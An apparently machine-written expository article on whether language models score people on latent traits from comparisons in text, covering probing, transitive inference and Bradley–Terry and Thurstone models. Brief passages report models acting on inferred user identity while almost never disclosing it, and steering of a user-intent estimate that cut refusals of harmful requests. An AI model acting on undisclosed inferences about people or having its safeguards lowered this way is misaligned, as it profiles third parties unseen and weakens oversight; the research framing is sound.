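# How language models infer latent traits of people from relational cues in text

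## What relational cues are, and what it means for a model to score a person

A relational cue is any piece of text that places people relative to one another. For example, a manager might call one accountant more careful than another, a league table might put one player above the next, or an email might show an assistant waiting for approval. Large language models are the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their training text and users' messages contain many such cues. It is an open question whether a model only has the cues available as text or turns them into something like a number for each person, and whether that number then affects what the model does.

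Suppose a user sends an assistant this message:

> I manage a small accounts team. Ana is more careful than Ben, Ben is more careful than Cem, and Cem is more careful than Dee. Can you draft a plan for the year-end audit, with a name next to each job?

The manager has compared only three of the six possible pairs among the four people. A reader can work out the other three by transitive inference. For example, Ana ranks above Ben and Ben above Cem, so Ana ranks above Cem. The comparisons form a chain because they link only neighbours in the order. The request at the end does not mention carefulness, so if the model uses the comparisons there, it does so unprompted.

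The manager has made only order claims, which are about who has more of a trait. The message contains no level claims, which are about how much of the trait one person has, so all four colleagues might be meticulous, or all four slapdash. Readers infer level from order anyway. Brasoveanu and Rett (2017), in *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types*, analysed ratings from 90 students, who judged the conclusions that a fictional police chief drew from a detective's one-sentence reports. In one case, the chief heard that Martha is stronger than Bertha and concluded that Martha is strong. This does not strictly follow, yet around 40% of ratings counted this kind of inference as somewhat or strongly justified. The figure was under 20% when the conclusion was about the person placed lower, for example that Bertha is strong.

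The students treated negative adjectives much like positive ones, so wording matters. If the manager had written that Dee is more careless than Cem, the order would be the same, but some readers would presumably conclude that Dee is careless, whereas the original wording would have led them to conclude that Cem is careful. A model that rates Ana as careful makes the same inference as many people, though the message doesn't justify it.

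### Four kinds of cue

Explicit comparisons like the manager's are the easiest to work with, because the sentence names both the trait and the direction.

Rankings and contest results take more interpretation. Suppose the manager adds that Ana came top in the firm's last accuracy check, or that Ben found more errors than Cem in the same ledger. The first comes from a ranking of everyone, and the second is the result of one comparison on one day. Neither is a direct description of carefulness, so a reader has to decide how much carefulness affected the outcome. Ben may have found more errors only because he had more time.

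Signs of deference or power don't even state a comparison. "Cem won't send anything until Ben has looked at it" puts Ben above Cem in something, but it could be carefulness, seniority or office procedure. Sometimes the sign is in how people talk. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reviews earlier findings that people with less power tend to mirror the language of people with more, and that powerful people tend to be less polite. For the study itself, native speakers labelled film scenes in French and Egyptian Arabic. On the French scenes, they agreed almost perfectly about a speaker's gender (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about differences in power (0.57), so a researcher who wants to test a model on deference cues lacks a firm set of correct answers. Six language models agreed with the human labels on power even less, at 0.12 to 0.35.

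People infer traits like competence from who defers to whom. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, draws on sociological research in which members of small groups expected better work from people of higher status, even when the source of that status had no bearing on the task. He paired two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to rate film reviews, and labelled one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee. The "junior" copy moved its rating towards its partner's in 59% of trials, while the "senior" copy did so in 24%. This shows that a status label alone can change how readily one model defers to another, though the experiment did not test how models score people. But the asymmetry vanished when Barkett gave the senior label to a weaker model paired with a stronger one.

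In the remaining kind of cue, users compare someone else with themselves. When the manager writes "Ana always catches what I miss", the comparison places the manager below Ana, so it is informative about both Ana and the user.

### Traits, scores, activations and probes

Colleagues can't see carefulness directly, so they infer it from things like a clean ledger or a form that came back twice. A property that has to be inferred this way is called a latent trait; competence and warmth are others. A latent score is a number, estimated from evidence, that places a person on the trait. The manager's message gives only the order of the four people, so scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Ana, Ben, Cem and Dee would fit it, and so would 90, 12, 11 and 2. Estimating the gaps between scores takes more comparisons, including some that conflict, and an assumption about how the comparisons arise. In the Bradley–Terry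 model, for example, the chance that one person is placed above another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Scores make transitive inference easier than separate sentences do. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) explains why for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. If each item has its own number and the network answers by comparing numbers, it needs no extra mechanism for transitive inference. When Ana's number is higher than Ben's and Ben's is higher than Cem's, Ana's is also higher than Cem's.

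If a language model held such a score, the score would have to be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used a fairly small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. Each list has 3,584 numbers at the layer they studied.

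None of those entries is labeled "carefulness". To look for it, researchers train a probe, a simple predictor that takes activations as input and estimates some quantity. For the audit team, one would write many messages of the same kind, record the activations at each colleague's name, train the probe to predict each colleague's position in the order, and then test how well it does on messages not used in training.

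A correct guess may be weak evidence that a model has inferred a trait, because the input may already reveal the answer, as Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*. The manager names the four colleagues in order from most to least careful, so a probe that had learned only to tell early names from late ones would get all four right. The names are also in alphabetical order, so a probe that had learned only that order would do equally well. Garg reexamined four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and compared their scores with what a predictor could achieve from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

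### Stating, encoding and using

Saying that a model "scores" people can mean three things: the model can give their order on a trait when prompted, its activations encode a score, or the score affects its behavior even when the prompt doesn't ask about the trait. Evidence for one of these doesn't settle whether the others are true.

A model can state which of two people is more careful without encoding a number for either of them. If the manager asks about Ana and Dee, the model could find the sentence about Ana and Ben, then the one about Ben and Cem, then the one about Cem and Dee, and correctly answer "Ana".

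Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found signs that models often do work this way. They gave language models invented facts comparing the heights of named people who were next to each other in the order, then asked about other pairs. They also asked about familiar orders, such as countries by population, without supplying any facts. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy on the familiar orders rose with the distance between the two items, as expected if the model compares stored ranks, since ranks far apart are hard to confuse. On the invented facts, accuracy fell with distance, as expected if each extra link adds another chance of error. Height is not a latent trait, and the supplied facts were not opinions that could be wrong, but the layout is the same as in the manager's message. The evidence for these large models comes from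 their answers and the length of their reasoning, so it is consistent with step-by-step chaining but doesn't rule out that the models also represented some score.

An encoded score would look more like the result in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026). Small networks were trained only on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order, and their internal representations of the items settled along a single line, in rank order. But those networks learned one fixed order over a whole training run, while an assistant would have to build the line for Ana, Ben, Cem and Dee from a single message.

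Even if the model does encode this and a careful probe finds it, the model may still assign the audit jobs alphabetically, as it would have if the manager had compared no one. Encoding without use is well documented on tasks that don't involve people. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on a task of counting the letters in words, probes recovered the counts with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. Their accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case. When the model had just given a wrong answer, a probe on its last layer identified the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance. So encoding information doesn't guarantee that a model will state it, even in a direct answer.

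Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Suppose the model's plan gives Ana final sign-off and puts a second checker beside Dee. The comparisons have plainly affected the plan, but the model may have drawn directly on the sentence "Ana is more careful than Ben" while writing it, without using a score. To show that the model used a score, researchers have to alter the activations, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the plan changes. Geng and colleagues did not do this for the trait directions they found, and they acknowledge that the model may never use a structure that matches human impressions. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did intervene on a model's estimate of its user in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. When they pushed the estimate of the user's intent towards "benign", the model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%, although the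 requests stayed the same. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) adds a useful check, which is whether the shift a cue causes in the activations tracks the shift it causes in behaviour.

A model can also act on what it has inferred about someone without mentioning it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues let versions of Claude see who their user supposedly was. When the supposed user was a well-known AI figure, the models reported slightly less confidence in their own behaviour (1.4 percentage points on average, up to 5 for one researcher), yet they mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of all trials. The cue in that study was a name rather than a comparison, but in the audit example a model could similarly write a plan that gives Dee a second checker without explaining why, even if it would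 politely decline a request from the manager to rank the team.

### Whose score it is, and whether it is right

The manager is the user. Ana, Ben, Cem and Dee are third parties, people in the text who are not taking part in the conversation. Much of the existing research concerns the user model, meaning a language model's internal representation of the person it is talking to, and its results may not apply to third parties. A conversation usually has one user, so the model needs to maintain only one such representation. Scoring four colleagues requires four scores, each attached to the right name, and a model that can represent its user could still mix these up.

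The scores also affect different people. If the model scores the manager low on competence, it may simplify its explanations or offer too much reassurance, and the manager can notice and push back. If it scores Dee low, the score affects a plan or reference that the manager reads. Dee has no chance to object and may never find out.

Whether the score is correct is a separate question. Holmov and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour depends on who it believes the user is, which may differ from who the user actually is. "Belief" here means the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers when researchers ask it a multiple-choice question about the user. A score for a third party also depends on the writer's view of that person, which may be wrong. The manager may dislike Dee, or may have seen only one bad week in March. A model that ranks Dee last would then have read the message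 correctly but still be wrong about Dee.

Geng and colleagues used volunteers' impressions of fictional characters as the standard for checking what a model's activations showed when it read the characters' own lines. For most characters, the two agreed to some degree. They disagreed when a character talks one way and acts another. Aladdin's clever talk registered in the activations as studious and disciplined, but the volunteers saw him as a spontaneous goof-off.

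Researchers seldom have a record of how careful Dee is, but they can check a model's score against what the message supports. They therefore start by working out which orders, and which gaps between people, a given set of comparisons justifies. Then they test the model's answers on texts where neither alphabetical order nor order of mention reveals the ranking. After that, they can look for a score inside the model and alter it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They need these results to judge the risks with much confidence. One risk is to the privacy of people like Dee, whom a model may profile from remarks they never saw. The other is sycophancy, agreement with a user beyond what the evidence warrants, which could arise if the model gives in more readily to users who seem to rank high or is too gentle with those who seem to rank low.

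## Working out what a set of comparisons supports

Since the 1920s, statisticians have studied what can be inferred from a set of comparisons, such as those between chess players, foods or handwriting samples. They call this paired comparison. Repeated comparisons of the same two things often give different results. If four supervisors compare Ana with Ben, three may find Ana more careful and one may find Ben more careful. Statisticians use models to estimate the distance between two latent scores from the size of that majority, which a single comparison can't show.

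### Two models of a comparison

The older model comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which Thurstone considered why a judge who compares the same two handwriting samples many times does not always prefer the same one. He proposed that the judge's impression of each sample varies around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. He spaced the scale so that the impressions of each sample follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

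In the audit team, Ana's showing on any one occasion would vary normally around her mean, s_A, and she would come out above Ben whenever her showing was higher than his. If everyone's showings have the same spread, σ, and don't affect one another, then:

P(i over j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Thurstone treated this as the simplest of five cases and thought it good enough for "rather coarse scaling". In the other cases, the spreads may differ or the two impressions may be correlated. He worked through an example of unequal spreads in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Three samples, A, B and C, lie in rising order, and each sample's impressions vary one and a half times as much as those of the sample below it. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is one and a half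 times as wide as the gap between A and B. So if one colleague's work is erratic, equal majorities don't necessarily mean equal gaps.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a different curve links the gap to the outcome:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The model can also be written by giving each person a strength, π = exp(s), so that the chance that i comes out above j is π_i / (π_i + π_j). This works like a raffle in which Ana holds three tickets and Ben holds one, so Ana has a three-in-four chance of winning. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls coming to the problem through taste tests, where people find it easier to compare two samples than to judge many at once.

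The choice between Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model rarely matters in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) notes that the two usually give very similar fitted results. It also describes a way to derive both models from how a reporter forms an impression. If a supervisor averages many small observations of Ana, the impression is roughly normally distributed, which gives Thurstone's model. If the supervisor goes by the single strongest observation, the result is the Bradley–Terry model.

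The Bradley–Terry formula also applies when one person passes a test that another fails. In the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, a person's odds of passing a test are exp(ability − difficulty). If exactly one of Ana and Ben passes a ledger check, the difficulty cancels out, and the odds that Ana passed are exp(s_A − s_B). This assumes that the check measures carefulness and that both took it under the same conditions.

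### When reports conflict

Suppose Ana comes out above Ben in three of four reports, Ben comes out above Cem in three of four, and nobody compares Ana with Cem. The maximum-likelihood scores are the ones that make these reports most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, each gap is the logarithm of the odds:

s_A − s_B = ln(3/1) = 1.10

s_B − s_C = ln(3/1) = 1.10

s_A − s_C = 2.20

P(Ana over Cem) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.20)) = 0.90

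Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds that Ana ranks above Cem are 3 × 3 = 9 to one, a probability of 0.90. Hamilton and colleagues recount an argument for this rule that needs no scores. It compares Ana with Cem indirectly, by drawing one report on Ana and Ben and one on Ben and Cem. Ana wins if the reports favour Ana over Ben and Ben over Cem, which has probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Cem wins if both reports go the other way, which has probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Mixed results don't count, so Ana wins nine times as often as Cem. Thurstone's model with equal spreads gives almost the same probability, 0.91.

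Still, the figure of 0.90 depends on the model, since nobody compared Ana with Cem. Under a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, Ana's chance against Cem is at least as high as the larger of the two known chances, so it is 0.75 or more. The estimate is also based on only eight reports. A rough 95% interval around it runs from 0.27 to above 0.99, so it's still possible that Cem would usually come out above Ana.

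### When there is one report per pair

Maximum likelihood breaks down on the manager's message, which contains only one report per pair. Widening the gap between Ana and Ben always makes "Ana over Ben" more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues explain that scores are finite only if, however one divides the people into two groups, someone in each group has come out above someone in the other. A chain without conflicting reports fails this test because nobody has come out above Ana. Bradley described such cases as unusual in applications, but he was thinking of experiments with dozens of tastings per pair, whereas ordinary text normally has one statement per pair.

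The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about how scores are distributed before any reports come in. With a standard normal prior, scores average 0 and about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. For the chain of three, symmetry puts Ben at 0, Ana at x and Cem at −x, and the most probable scores satisfy:

x = 1 / (1 + exp(x))

The left side is the prior's pull towards zero, which grows with the score. The right side is the chance that the report on Ana and Ben would have gone the other way, which shrinks as the gap between their scores widens. The two sides are equal at x = 0.40, so the scores are 0.40 for Ana, 0 for Ben and −0.40 for Cem, and the chance that a comparison would favour Ana over Cem is 0.69.

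In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) gives reasons to choose a normal prior. A normal prior treats everyone alike before the reports arrive, and adding someone whom nobody has compared does not change the other scores. It also treats winning and losing symmetrically, so replacing "more careful" with "more careless" throughout reverses the sign of every score. A completely flat prior brings back maximum likelihood and its infinite gaps. None of Whelan's criteria determines how wide the prior should be, though the width has a large effect.

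| Reports | Method | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Chance of Ana over Cem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four for each neighbouring pair | Maximum likelihood | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | – | 0.90 |
| Three of four for each neighbouring pair | Standard normal prior | 0.51 | 0 | −0.51 | – | 0.73 |
| One for each neighbouring pair | Standard normal prior | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | – | 0.69 |
| One for each neighbouring pair | Normal prior three times as wide | 1.56 | 0 | −1.56 | – | 0.96 |
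| One for each neighbouring pair, with Dee | Standard normal prior | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.41 | 0.62 |
| One for each of the six pairs | Standard normal prior | 0.80 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.80 | 0.74 |

Tripling the width of the prior while keeping the same two sentences raises the chance that Ana ranks above Cem from 0.69 to 0.96. The order is the same in every row, but the probabilities depend heavily on what the reader assumed beforehand.

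Adding Dee widens the gaps at the ends of the order and narrows the one in the middle. The gap between Ana and Ben is 0.35, while the gap between Ben and Cem is only 0.12. Ben and Cem end up close because each has one comparison in their favour and one against, whereas Ana has only a favourable one and Dee only an unfavourable one. Nothing the manager wrote suggests that Ben and Cem are close. The report that Cem is more careful than Dee also raises Cem's score, which lowers the chance of Ana over Cem from 0.69 to 0.62, although the report doesn't mention Ana. With independent reports on all six pairs, the spacing is almost even. A language model's internal scores for the four colleagues would be consistent with this calculation if they bunched in the middle, but even spacing would not be a mistake, because the message fixes only the order.

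Some wording also indicates the size of a gap, such as "far more careful" or "about as careful". *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models that handle such answers with cut-points. A large enough difference produces "far more", and a small enough one produces "no preference". In the review's main example, 303 students in Vienna compared universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, the fitted probabilities were 0.61 for London, 0.28 for Paris and 0.11 for no preference. But estimating cut-points takes many comparisons, and a single message isn't enough to work out how large a difference this manager would call "far more".

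### From order to level

In both models, the chance of each outcome depends only on a difference between two scores. Add 5 to every score and each difference stays the same:

(s_A + 5) − (s_B + 5) = s_A − s_B

No set of comparisons, however large, can distinguish a careful team from a careless one if the differences between members are the same in both. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, deal with this by requiring the scores to add up to zero, but this is a convention and gives no information about the people. Cattelan gives the example of two people who express the same preferences, although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) points out that one item can rank above another in attractiveness without either being attractive.

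This is the mathematical counterpart of the fact that "Ana is taller than Ben" doesn't entail "Ana is tall".

To infer how much of a trait someone has from a ranking, a reader needs information beyond the comparisons. The text might describe one person's level directly. If Ben is careful and Ana is more careful than Ben, then Ana is careful too. If Cem is less careful than Ben, Cem may or may not be careful. The reader might also know how difficult a test is. In the Rasch model, the difficulty cancels out when one compares two people on the same test, but if Ana passes a check that most accountants fail, that is evidence of how careful she is.

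This is consistent with the worked examples, in which Ana's estimate is 0.40, because zero is only the assumed average in the prior. A reader who takes the prior to describe accountants in general has supplied an anchor, and can then treat "Ana is more careful than Ben" as weak evidence that Ana is more careful than most. With the standard normal prior, Ana's estimate from that sentence alone is 0.34 above average and Ben's is 0.34 below. The evidence is weaker if colleagues tend to be alike. For example, if scores within a team vary half as much, the shift falls to 0.11.

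A similar calculation may partly explain why some readers in Brasoveanu and Rett's study inferred level from order. It can't be the full explanation, because the calculation moves the estimates for both people equally far from the average, whereas readers drew conclusions mainly about the higher-placed person.

The unit of the scale is also relative. A gap of 1.10 means that reports favour one person by three to one; it does not measure an amount of carefulness. If Ana is only slightly more careful than Ben but every supervisor notices, their scores will be far apart.

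### People whom no comparison connects

Suppose a second message, from another office, places Eli above Fay. Adding 5 to both Eli's and Fay's scores would not change the fit to either message, so the two messages do not show whether Ana is more careful than Eli. The standard normal prior still gives a 0.52 chance that she is, but only because it assumes that both offices have the same average.

Statisticians call a set of comparisons connected if, however the people are divided into two groups, at least one comparison links someone in one group with someone in the other. A single sentence such as "Ben was always more careful than Fay" would connect the two offices. The comparison has to be about the same trait, so "Ben was always faster than Fay" would not connect the offices on carefulness.

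Once a set is connected, missing pairs are less of a problem. Bradley analyses 372 judgements of four versions of a food product, in which the tasters never compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted scores still give the third a 0.62 chance of being preferred to the fourth, based on how each did against the other two.

Some connected sets give much better estimates than others. Vojnović and Yun show that accuracy depends on how well connected the comparisons are, and chains do badly because removing any one comparison splits them. Errors also add up along a chain. With four reports per neighbouring pair, split three to one, the standard error is about 1.15 for the gap between Ana and Ben and about 2 for the gap between Ana and Dee.

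### When one person makes all the comparisons

The calculations so far treat each report as independent, but one person's statements are not independent of each other. If the manager writes four times that Ana is more careful than Ben, counting these as four independent reports raises the chance that Ana is more careful from 0.66 to 0.81, although the manager has only repeated an opinion. Stating all six pairs also adds little if the manager already had the whole order in mind.

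Thurstone noticed that a judge's impressions of the two samples in a comparison could be correlated. A judge in a generous mood, for example, may see more merit than usual in both. The extra generosity largely cancels, so it does little harm to the order, but a given majority then implies a smaller gap between the samples. A three-to-one majority implies a gap of 0.95 on Thurstone's scale if the impressions are uncorrelated, and 0.67 if their correlation is 0.5. Thurstone also described the opposite effect, in which a fine sample makes the one beside it look worse.

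Bias towards a particular person does not cancel out. If the manager consistently underrates Dee, the comparisons give Dee a score that reflects the manager's view, and more statements from the manager only make that score look more certain. Detecting the bias requires comparisons from other reporters. Such effects can be large. Among Cattelan's students, knowing Italian raised a student's score for Milan by about 1.0, roughly the gap between the most and least popular of the six universities in the whole sample. Nobody could have separated Milan's general appeal from the effect of knowing Italian using only one student's choices.

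Pooling judgements from reporters who disagree can also hide real differences of opinion. Bradley describes two tasters who compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One preferred the meat from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other in 7 of 10. When Bradley pooled their judgements, he found no sign of a difference between the diets, but a separate test showed that the tasters clearly disagreed. If two managers disagree about Ana in the same way, the pooled scores may make the whole team look equally careful, even though neither manager believes that.

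### Cycles, tests of fit and more than one order

Reports can also form a cycle, with Ana above Ben, Ben above Cem and Cem above Ana. No set of scores satisfies all three, but one cycle is weak evidence against a single order, because cycles can arise by chance. If the true gaps between neighbours in the order are 1.10 each, as in the first worked example, three independent reports, one on each pair, form a cycle 11% of the time.

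Repeated reports allow a sharper test of the Bradley–Terry model, under which the two directions of a cycle are equally likely. In the same example, the cycle Ana–Ben–Cem–Ana has probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.056, and the reverse has probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, which is also 0.056. If one direction keeps appearing more often than the other, the model is wrong.

More general tests compare the majorities in the data with those that the fitted scores predict. Thurstone pointed out in *The Measurement of Value* that his scale allowed such checks of internal consistency even though its unit was subjective. Whether a check is possible depends on which pairs people compared. Bradley's tasters compared five pairs of products, and the model had three gaps between scores to fit, so the data could depart from the model in two ways. The misfit was no larger than chance would produce.

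The manager's chain of four people has three compared pairs and three gaps between scores, so some set of scores will always fit it perfectly, even if "careful" means accuracy in one sentence and punctuality in the next. The message therefore can't provide evidence that the team differs along a single scale. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) adds that a test covers only the pairs that someone has compared. The paper also shows that when data cover every pair, detecting a departure half as large takes about four times as many reports per pair.

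If no single order fits the reports, they may come from several orders. Three supervisors might rank the team Ana > Ben > Cem, Ben > Cem > Ana and Cem > Ana > Ben. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three supervisors rank Ana above Ben, two rank Ben above Cem, and two rank Cem above Ana.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a mixture model for such cases. It assumes that each report is based on one of several orders, selected with some probability, and follows the Bradley–Terry model with that order's scores. Another term allows for answers picked at random. The study used language models' own choices, for example between jokes, and a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single order did. This is little evidence of how a model reads comparisons between people, but the method would suit a file of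 reports from many supervisors. It needs far more data than one message provides, since the study had repeated choices for every pair of 50 items.

The study's first step was to look for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, but these need careful interpretation when the data are about people. Suppose Ana is slightly more careful than Ben on average but very erratic, while Ben and Cem are both steady and Ben is the more careful of the two. Ben will come out above Cem in almost every comparison, but Ana may come out above Cem in only a little more than half. That violates the strong condition, even though the three people have a single order of average carefulness.

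### Several traits at once

Bradley found that when the model did not fit, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and it swayed the comparisons that involved it. People differ in several ways at once, and a vague word such as "better" lets the reporter switch between them. Suppose Ana is the most careful of three colleagues, Ben is the fastest and Cem is the kindest, and a supervisor always goes by the trait on which two people differ most. With these scores, the supervisor's judgements form a cycle:

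| | Careful | Fast | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cem | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose Ana beats Ben on care, Ben beats Cem on speed, and Cem beats Ana on kindness. Cattelan describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that can represent patterns like this one by giving each item a position on a plane instead of a line, but it doesn't produce a final ranking.

Thurstonian item response theory, which comes from personality testing, estimates several traits from comparisons between descriptions. A respondent might choose whether "I check my work twice" or "I put people at ease" fits them better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gives a version that covers five traits. Each statement has a value equal to the person's score on the relevant trait multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects that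 trait. The answer depends on the difference between the two values, as in Thurstone's original model. Okada and colleagues applied this version to language models playing 50 invented characters, so the study concerns how models answer as an assigned character, not what they infer about people from comparisons.

Counting how often a person picks the statements for each trait does not allow comparisons between people. Everyone makes the same number of choices, so the counts always add up to the same total, and someone high on every trait can look like someone low on every trait. The model can tell them apart if some statements describe the low end of a trait. Suppose the choice is between "I check my work twice" and "I make people uneasy", and both statements reflect their traits equally strongly. The first has a pull equal to the person's carefulness and the second has a pull of minus the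 person's warmth, so the difference is carefulness plus warmth. A person high on both traits will therefore choose differently from a person low on both.

The shared statements are the anchor here, because every respondent answers them and researchers estimate their properties from many people. A manager could produce similar data by choosing which of two fixed descriptions better fits each colleague. The sentence "Ana is more careful than Ben" contains no fixed description, only another person whose carefulness is equally unknown.

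## How a model gets from comparisons to an order

Suppose the manager's team has a fifth member, Eve, and the message adds that Dee is more careful than Eve. The message then implies that Ben is more careful than Dee without comparing them directly, so a model has to infer this. It can compare stored positions for Ben and Dee or go through the sentences that link them. Only stored positions amount to latent scores. The two methods tend to fail on different questions, so a model's errors give some indication of which one it uses.

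The example needs a fifth person because a model can use a shortcut on a chain of four. Every pair the manager left out of the original message includes Ana or Dee. Ana appears only as the more careful person and Dee only as the less careful one, so a model can answer all three questions by checking which side of "more careful than" a name is on. In the chain of five, this shortcut works for every unstated pair except Ben and Dee.

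### Two ways to work out an answer

Russin and colleagues wrote out both methods as algorithms. To put the team on a line, a model could start by placing anyone, say Cem, at 0. One sentence ranks Ben directly above Cem, so Ben gets 1, and another ranks Ana above Ben, so Ana gets 2. Below Cem, Dee gets −1 and Eve gets −2. The model can then answer each question with one comparison. For example, Ben's 1 is higher than Dee's −1, so Ben is more careful.

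Chaining needs no such preparation. The model starts with one of the two people in the question and moves from sentence to sentence in one direction, either up or down the order. If it goes down from Ben, it passes Cem and reaches Dee, so Ben ranks higher. If it goes up, it reaches Ana and runs out of sentences without finding Dee, so Dee must be below Ben.

Both methods can fail. Positions on a line may be imprecise, like the judges' impressions in Thurstone's model. If the error in the difference between two positions is normal with spread σ, the chance of a correct answer about people d places apart is:

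P(correct) = Φ(d / σ)

Accuracy rises with d, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. A chain fails when the model runs out of steps before it reaches the other person or an end of the order. If the model then guesses:

P(correct) = 1/2 + 1/2 × P(the chain finishes in time)

The table applies both formulas to an order of nine people, excluding questions about the two at the ends. It uses the study's illustrative settings, with σ = 3 and a limit that is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five steps.

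| Places apart | Stored line | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Neighbours are the hardest pairs to order with the line but the easiest with chaining, because a single sentence compares them directly. The last column therefore shows a reverse distance effect, with accuracy falling as people get further apart, but this depends on the settings. With a limit of one step, chaining would be right 75% of the time for people six places apart and only 55% for people two places apart. This is because people six places apart are next to the ends of the order, where a chain that starts in the wrong direction stops immediately.

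### How training can produce a line

Singh trained small networks on neighbouring pairs, each with a single layer and about 50,000 parameters. Each learned an order of 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary tokens. With 15 items, the network learned the training pairs almost immediately. Its accuracy on distant pairs rose later, while its representations of the items moved onto a line. Positions on that line correlated with the true ranks at 0.96. The network's confidence also grew with the distance between two items, even when all its answers were correct.

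Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated with further training. Singh took all the measurements when that accuracy peaked, so they show the line at its best.

The line formed only when training included weight decay, a penalty that favours small parameters. Singh's explanation assumes that the network reads a score s for each item by measuring how far its representation extends in one fixed direction. Training then has to separate neighbours by at least some margin γ:

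s_(i+1) − s_i ≥ γ

Of the representations that satisfy this condition, weight decay favours those with the smallest total squared length. Any component perpendicular to the fixed direction adds length without helping any comparison, so it shrinks to zero and leaves every item on one line. Items three places apart are then at least 3γ apart in score, so the network orders distant pairs correctly without having trained on them.

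Singh also looked for lines in a pretrained language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the evidence there is weaker. The model read digits, months and size words such as "tiny" and "enormous" one at a time, and Singh checked whether any of the three main directions of variation in its activations matched their order. The correlation was about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. Singh attributes the low figure for months to the calendar being circular, but with twelve items and three directions to choose from, chance alone would typically produce a best correlation of about 0.4.

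The directions for the three kinds of item were nearly at right angles, so the model had no general direction for "higher in an order". If this holds for traits, carefulness and speed would need separate directions. Singh did not alter the activations to test whether the model used these directions.

### Why the ends of the line spread out

In Singh's plots, the items in the middle of the order bunch together and those at the ends lie further apart. Singh suggests this is because an end item takes part in one training comparison and every other item in two, so end items can drift outwards more easily. Under the margin argument, however, the gaps should be equal. When scores average zero, the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared differences over all pairs, divided by the number of items. Widening any gap beyond γ increases some of those differences and reduces none. Every gap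 is therefore exactly γ, however many comparisons each item takes part in.

The stretch does appear if the fixed margin gives way to the kind of loss that Singh's networks minimised. For a choice between two answers, that loss is logistic. Each comparison contributes ln(1 + exp(−gap)), which keeps falling as the gap widens. With a penalty on the size of the scores, the total to minimise is:

Σ ln(1 + exp(−gap)) + (λ/2) Σ s²

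The scores that minimise this total are also the most probable scores in a Bradley–Terry model with a normal prior of variance 1/λ.

To see how wide each gap will be, imagine raising everyone above one gap by the same small amount. Only that gap changes. The gain is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(gap)), the chance that the comparison would have gone the other way, and the cost is proportional to λ times the sum of the raised scores. At the minimum, the two are equal:

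1 / (1 + exp(gap)) = λ × (sum of the scores above the gap)

The top gap has only one score above it. Lower down, the sum grows as it takes in more positive scores, and it is largest at the middle of the order. The left side must be largest there too, which means that the middle gaps are the narrowest. For a chain of seven people, the gaps are:

| Width of prior (1/√λ) | Gap at each end | Next gap in | Middle gaps |
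|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 2.12 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 6.33 | 5.83 | 5.65 |

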